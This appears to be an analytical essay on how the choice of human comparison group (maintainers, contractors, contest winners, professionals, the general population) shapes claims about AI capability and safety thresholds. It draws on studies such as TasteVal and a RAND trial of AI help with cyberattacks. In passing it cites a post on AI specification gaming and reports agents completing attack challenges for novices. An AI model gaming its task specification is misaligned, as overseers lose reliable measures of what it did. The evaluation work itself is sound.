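AI results on METR's issues matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11, for example, required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. Three AI models failed at it in about 30 attempts, so the contractor's time was the better guide to how hard the issue was for them.

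METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who knows the project. If learning the code takes 80 minutes, a maintainer could do the contractor's two-hour task in 40 minutes. If unfamiliarity instead multiplies the time by 12, the maintainer would need ten minutes.

The models and the contractors struggled for different reasons. Contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what a data-management program was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of the codebase. So the comparison with a new hire applies to how well these models did, but they wouldn't necessarily improve as a new hire does after a few weeks on the job. The models in this experiment were from 2024, and newer ones may handle large codebases much better.

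### Skill, practice and knowledge of the task

Familiarity covers several things that affect a human baseline differently. General skill, such as knowing how to program, helps with almost any task in the field. Practice with a format helps with tasks of the same kind, and knowledge of a particular task helps only with that task.

| | Human example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | METR's contractors had about five years of experience | Training on code and technical writing |
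| Practice with the format | Contest players know the standard techniques | Training on many similar tasks with automatic scoring |
| Knowledge of the particular task | Maintainers know their own code | The task or its solution was in the training data |

Recruited experts usually have the skills a task requires but haven't practiced that kind of task. The human teams that kept pace with the AI agents in Palisade's hacking contest had both the skills and the practice. A working security professional with the same general ability could be much slower on the same challenges, because contest puzzles aren't part of the job.

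One NanoGPT contributor spent 70 hours on a first record and 10 minutes on the latest, a 420-fold difference that reflects both practice and knowledge of the task. Most of the 70 hours went on learning the code and the submission process. But the contributor told METR that the 10-minute record was not representative, and the six records METR asked about in detail took 24 hours on average. Comparing the first record with that average gives a threefold gain from familiarity, which is more realistic than a 420-fold one.

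Although their tools and intuition got better, the contributors METR interviewed didn't find later improvements any faster, because the remaining ideas were harder to find. As with the contractors, familiarity seems to have saved a lot of time at the start without making the rest of the work much faster.

An evaluator can reduce the effect of format by letting people practise first. In a 2026 study of research skill, discussed below, human experts described experiments for a coding agent to run, and an automatic monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. The rejections didn't use up the experts' computing budget, so they probably did little harm to the scores. In a study that measured working time, such rejections would have made the experts look slower.

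### What an AI model has seen before

A model that has trained on a task's solution resembles a maintainer more than a contractor, so comparing it with people new to the task overstates its ability. METR found this problem when it started agents from an old speedrun record. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name later records when asked. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering any, but it used methods very similar to those used in three of them. METR notes that it is hard to prove whether a model remembered a method or worked it out.

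For its main experiment, METR started from a more recent record and checked that no model could name the later ones. This test is useful, but a model might still use something it can't recall when asked directly. METR also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on the speedrun. Such training would give a model extensive practice with the task, even if it had never seen the later solutions.

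METR keeps most of its time-horizon tasks private to reduce the chance that models train on them. But Wijk and colleagues released the RE-Bench tasks and the agents' attempts, so later models may have trained on them. A high RE-Bench score from a 2026 model is therefore weaker evidence of research ability than the same score would have been in 2024.

A model's training on published research is comparable to an expert's experience of reading papers and solving similar problems, so this kind of prior exposure is fair. The comparison becomes unfair when only one side already has the answer to the particular task.

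### TasteVal and the best of three experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) dealt with many of these problems. They wrote eight new machine-learning research tasks and kept them private. A person or an AI model chose the experiments, and the same coding agent always ran them, so programming speed didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one processor.

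The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn matched them to tasks in their own areas and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the human baseline needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it

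Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time as the human baseline. Its lead in final score was much smaller, at about 14%.

Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the human baseline. With 24 experts and eight tasks, that is the best of about three people. The model's result is an average over six attempts per task. Comparing an average AI attempt with a better-than-average human one makes the AI look weaker than it would against a typical expert.

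Jaffe and Sherburn plot the median expert's progress and report that the experts varied widely, but they don't give a multiplier against the median. The table gives a rough idea of what it might be, assuming that the computing time experts need is lognormally distributed and that exactly three experts tried each task.

| Human baseline | Multiplier if the log standard deviation is 0.5 | Multiplier if it is 1 |
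|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Best of three, as measured | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Best of 24 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Opus 5.5 may have been three to five times as efficient as a typical expert. If all 24 experts had tried every task, the best of them might have matched or beaten it. The last row probably overstates what a larger group would achieve, since most of the extra people would have been working outside their specialism.

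The published interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because it accounts for variation across tasks and AI attempts but treats the human results as fixed. Each task had about three experts, so adding one exceptional person could have changed that task's baseline considerably.

As with time horizons, changing the human baseline should have little effect on the trend, but the choice of measure has a large effect. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while models' final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

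Unlike the RE-Bench experts, these experts showed no clear sign that they would overtake the best models with a larger budget. The AI attempts were also far cheaper, with Opus 5.5 averaging $282 per attempt and experts averaging $9,123, including wages. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run the model 32 times and keep the best result.

A recruited baseline applies only to the conditions under which people worked. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method on four of the tasks, which is closer to real research. The multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. No experts tried the harder version, so the 0.54 compares a model that couldn't see the scoring method with experts who could. The experts would probably have done worse without it too, but measuring how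 much worse would require paying them to try the harder version.

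## How the choice of comparison group changes claims about automating expert work

In the 2025 ASIS hacking qualifier, GPT-5 Pro solved one challenge in 35 minutes. The table compares that result with five groups of people.

| Comparison group | Time on the challenge | GPT-5 Pro by comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest team | 25 minutes | 1.4 times as long | Measured |
| Median team among the 32 that solved it | 5 hours 52 minutes | 10 times as fast | Measured, but includes time on other challenges |
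| Median of all 368 active teams | Did not solve it | Succeeded where the median team failed | Measured |
| Hired professional working alone | 3 to 12 hours | 5 to 20 times as fast | Assumed |
| Person who already knows the system | 20 minutes to 4 hours 40 minutes | From 1.8 times as long to 8 times as fast | Assumed |

Nobody timed hired professionals on this challenge, so the fourth row assumes they need between half and twice the median solver's time. They might be faster because the solvers' times include work their teams did on other things, or slower because they lack teammates and contest practice. The last row starts with a professional who needs six hours and applies the gap METR found between contractors and maintainers, either by dividing that time by 5 to 18 or by subtracting 80 minutes. These two assumed rows are the most relevant to paid work but also the least certain.

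Using the winning time instead of the median solver's time makes this task look 14 times shorter. If every task in a benchmark had the same gap, the AI's time horizon would also be 14 times shorter.

This kind of error could delay a safety measure. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours of professional work, but measures the horizon with record times that are a twelfth as long as professionals need. The measured horizon would reach that threshold 3.6 doublings late, a delay of about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 5.7 months.

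A contest ranking can also make an AI look more ready for expert work than it is. GPT-5 Pro solved a challenge that 91% of active teams did not, but this doesn't show that it could replace a security professional, because many entrants aren't professionals and a contest challenge is only a small part of the job. The same contest can make an AI's time horizon look too short. Better timing would fix that error, but the AI's readiness for work would still be overstated.

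### The case for record holders

Records are easy to collect and hard to beat. If an AI system beats the best people under fair conditions, nobody can object that better people would have won. A comparison with average people stops being useful once most AI systems outperform them, but a record may still distinguish between the strongest systems. The best people may also contribute the most to research. Ten contributors account for 90% of the NanoGPT speedup, so an agent that only matched a typical contributor might add very little.

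*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test of whether three AI models could beat the record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy. According to the post, this speedrun was chosen because the task is well defined and people have put some effort into it but haven't optimised it very aggressively. The limited optimisation makes the test easier to run, but it also makes a win weaker evidence that AI can outperform the best people, since they may not have tried very hard.

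Records are much more informative when the AI wins, because a system that beats the fastest person has also beaten everyone slower, including the professionals in that field who tried the task. If it loses, it might still be better than nearly all of them, as GPT-5 Pro probably was on the ASIS challenge.

Comparing AI with the best person in a human sample also poses a statistical problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework, considers this standard but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Its most demanding profile uses the 99th percentile instead. In a sample of 1,000 people, ten are above that level, so one exceptional person can't move it much.

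Elite comparisons are best suited to thresholds for abilities that very few people have. For example, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models capable of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Average biologists would be the wrong comparison because the concern is that a model could supply a skill most of them lack.

### The case for working professionals

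A company choosing between AI and a new employee needs to know what someone it could hire would achieve, and at what cost. It can rarely hire the winner of an elite contest at an ordinary wage. A typical professional's working time, unlike a contest rank, also has a direct price.

Hired participants' effort depends on their pay and conditions, so hiring people doesn't guarantee a good baseline. *ABC-Bench* paid a flat $200 per task. For someone who used the full five hours, that came to $40 an hour, about a third of the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn count as salary for their experts. Low pay per task may encourage people to rush. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that poorly motivated participants can produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

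The *ABC-Bench* baseline is otherwise a good example to follow. The researchers told the biologists not to use AI, then checked screenshots from the hiring platform and compared the submissions with AI-generated answers. They also ran each model ten times and compared its average score with the average human score, so neither side gained from having only its best attempt counted.

Even a good professional baseline isn't enough to forecast hiring. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark results may not translate into productivity, because fitting AI into real work causes friction. They propose that AI companies track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and the split of research spending between capital and labour.

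Headcount and spending seem right for measuring how much automation has happened, because a company's AI could match professionals on every test while its headcount stayed the same. But they change only after a company has adopted the AI, so they give little advance warning. It therefore makes sense to keep capability tests alongside them, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend.

### The case for the general population

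"Human-level" has no fixed meaning if one benchmark compares AI with students, another with contest winners and a third with the researchers' colleagues. A broad sample of people gives the phrase the same meaning across benchmarks. It also shows how an AI's strengths and weaknesses compare with those of people in general, which a sample of specialists can't show.

The Google DeepMind framework divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. People and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. An AI's score on each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms. A system above the median on nine faculties but below it on the tenth would still have a significant weakness.

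Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to measure difficulty against the whole world's population. They define a task's level as

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who would succeed, and the base B sets the size of each step. With B = 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in 1,000 can do is at level 3. B is estimated separately for each type of ability so that levels mean the same thing across types.

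No test has been taken by a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues therefore took human results from existing tests, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, and had a language model estimate how that population would do. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and report low errors for the best version. This is encouraging, but predicting one group's results from another's is much easier than predicting results for everyone on Earth, and no worldwide results exist to check the estimates against.

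Testing ordinary people can expose bad answer keys. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether statements were supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. An AI that scored 90% on that benchmark would match the answer key better than people do, but it would not necessarily be better at recognising support.

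For expert work, though, a general sample is too broad. Suppose one adult in 2,000 can write a working software exploit. A random sample of 1,000 adults would have a 61% chance of containing nobody who can. In that case, the first AI to write a simple exploit would outrank everyone in the sample. The world-population scale has a similar problem. Its top category starts at level 5, which with B = 10 means one person in 100,000, or about 80,000 people worldwide. That category could include both tasks that a good professional can do and tasks that only a world champion can.

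*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing a system on the actual workflow before deploying it, because a cognitive profile can't replace that test. A general sample of people is the right comparison group for claims about human-level general intelligence, but a poor one for forecasting hiring or setting thresholds for hacking ability.

### Contest tasks and jobs

Choosing the right comparison group doesn't help much if the task is wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 AI benchmarks, found that researchers often reused existing tasks without checking that they represented the ability being measured. Contest challenges are a clear example of this problem, since their designers made them to be fair and entertaining.

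Include Security compares contests with penetration tests, in which a client pays professionals to look for weaknesses in its systems. The main differences are:

| | Hacking contest | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find one flag, usually by an intended route | Find as many real weaknesses as possible |
| Checking | The website accepts or rejects the flag | Someone has to confirm each finding |
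| Size | Often one small program | Sometimes millions of lines of code |
| Product | The flag | A report on each flaw and its severity |
| Cost of breaking the rules | Disqualification | Possible damage to systems the tester had no permission to touch |

Checking an agent's reports takes both technical skill and knowledge of what the client intended. Include Security gives the example of a page that appears to expose private data but is meant to be public. An agent could reproduce this "flaw" perfectly and still be wrong. If one in ten of an agent's reports is valid and each takes half an hour to check, the client needs five hours of skilled work per real weakness.

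The other parts of the job also limit how much time a fast agent can save. If finding weaknesses takes 40% of the hours on an assessment, an agent that does it ten times as fast cuts the total by 36%.

Include Security employs experienced testers, so its conclusion that AI still needs them suits its interests. But the trial on a university network also suggests that AI's findings need checking, since two of the best agent's 11 reports were invalid. The size difference may matter less now than when the article appeared. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That result doesn't show whether the model can judge what matters to a client or stay within the agreed limits.

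Companies can also make the work more like a contest. Include Security observes that in successful AI searches for vulnerabilities, people often narrow the problem to a small piece of code and give the model examples of past flaws. Setting up such a search is still part of the expert's job, but one expert could perhaps set up many.

### What a comparison with novices shows

For some security questions, the most important comparison is with people who have little skill. A model that is no better than a professional could still be dangerous if it lets thousands of beginners do what only professionals could do before.

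*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI chatbots help people carry out cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial from RAND, a research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some more technical, attempted three complete attacks, and half of the participants had AI chatbots. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the effects were generally not statistically significant.

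Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their slow times would lower the AI group's average speed. AI could therefore speed up a given novice by a factor of more than 2.2.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The people running them gave simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In one case, a model saved time by building on what another model had already done to the target, so some of the times may be too short.

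The two studies lead to very different conclusions about the risk from beginners. The trial suggested that a chatbot didn't help them much, while the later test showed that an agent could do almost all the work for them. Part of the difference came from better models and part from replacing a chatbot with an agent that can run commands, but RAND's results don't show how much each contributed.

The later test is strong evidence that beginners using agents could carry out these attacks. It doesn't show how the agents compare with professionals, because RAND didn't time any professionals. RAND also points out that nobody was defending the target systems. A beginner whose agent succeeded here might fail against a security team that noticed the attack.

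### How developers decide that a threshold has been crossed

AI developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model. On automated research, the summaries of Anthropic's recent cards compare models with the company's own staff. They do not give a number of hours, although a threshold could be based on human time, such as whether a model can complete a month of a researcher's work.

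Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them rates the risk from automated AI research as low, partly because the model is "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Anthropic writes that the earlier Claude Opus 5 is "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

The TasteVal results from Jaffe and Sherburn seem to contradict this. Fable 5.1 had a compute multiplier of 1.72 against the best expert on each task, and Opus 5 had a multiplier of 1.29. Both intervals include 1, so neither model was clearly better than the best experts, but they were not far behind.

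The comparison groups explain some of the difference, because Anthropic's researchers know the company's code, data and past experiments, whereas the TasteVal experts were outsiders. But the tasks probably explain more. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problem and supplied a quick, reliable score. A researcher at an AI company also has to decide which problems are worth solving, often without a clear score and at a much larger scale.

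The experts didn't have to be very inventive on these tasks either. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to label how original each submission was. It classed 72% of the experts' submissions as combinations of known methods, 20% as tuning of an existing recipe, and 8% as changes to part of a known method. It classed no submission, from the experts or the AI systems, as a newly invented method. A good score therefore shows skill at choosing and combining known ideas.

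In the transcripts, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance, a weakness that would matter in a research job. So its TasteVal score and Anthropic's judgement could both be right, though outsiders can't test a comparison with Anthropic's own staff.

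Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 didn't cross the research threshold because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This comparison takes little effort and is reasonable if the judgement about Mythos 5 is sound, but any error in that judgement carries over to every model cleared by comparison with Mythos 5.

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, has no human baseline. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach this level.

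This approach suits a security decision because a working attack on a hospital is equally harmful whether a professional would have needed a day or a month to develop it. It also avoids most of the problems with measuring how long humans take. Some uncertainty remains because people still have to judge what counts as "many" systems or a "novel" attack.

### Which research forecasts depend on the human baseline

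Changing the human baseline can weaken a claim that AI has passed experts without changing a forecast of how fast AI will improve. If the TasteVal experts had been twice as efficient, Opus 5.5's multiplier would be 1.15 instead of 2.3, and its interval would start at about 0.6, so the claim that it beat the experts would no longer be secure. But every other model's multiplier would also halve, so the rate of improvement would stay the same.

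Jaffe and Sherburn put that rate into the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI will far exceed human ability. The median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues and that progress on small tasks carries over to frontier research. Those assumptions affect the date far more than the skill of the 24 experts does. However, Jaffe and Sherburn warn that different experts could also change the measured trend, as would happen if the new experts were much better on some tasks than on others.

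In a second model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, AI improves its own software without further human help. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the rate they measured could sustain this process across most of the plausible range if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the rate could sustain it only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI can replace research staff, which Anthropic says its models are not close to doing.

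### What a claim based on a record should disclose

In 2025, Wei and colleagues published a checklist for reporting human baselines. Romero and colleagues cite their work when describing common faults in such baselines, including small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which draws on the same work, developers should report the number and qualifications of participants, the time and tools they were allowed, and what motivated them to do well. For full marks, developers must also report how long participants actually spent on a typical question.

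*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and some details appeared in none of them. The developers could have fixed some of these problems by copying each other's best practices.

A developer who sees the AI's score before choosing a comparison group could pick a flattering one, such as the median of all registered teams instead of the median of those that tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, lists calibrating baselines among the steps to take before running the evaluation.

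A contest record can't meet all of *STREAM (ChemBio)*'s requirements, because the organisers often don't know who the entrants were or how they worked. The standard has a separate rule for developers without a human baseline, who must explain why they have none and offer another comparison along with its main uncertainties. That rule seems a better fit for most records. For a record to be useful, a developer should disclose at least the following, and write "unknown" where necessary:

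- How many people or teams entered, and how many seriously tried the task.
- How many solved it, and how the evaluator treated those who failed.
- How many people worked on the winning entry.
- When the clock started and stopped, and whether it ran while people slept or did other work.
- How much practice people had with this kind of task, and whether the AI could have trained on the solution.
- What AI help people could use, and whether anyone checked.
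- How many attempts each side had, and whether the result is the best, the median or the average.

TasteVal, which uses recruited experts, fits most of this information into a few lines. Jaffe and Sherburn also report that the experts worked for a median of 67 hours and the median AI run lasted 48 hours, with a limit of 120 hours of elapsed time for both.

But they say only that at least two experts tried each task, which leaves some doubt about how strong the human baseline is on individual tasks. If the log of the computing time experts need has a standard deviation of 1, the best of two experts typically needs 1.8 times as much computing time as the best of five. A table with the number of experts on each task would let readers adjust for this without revealing anything about the tasks.
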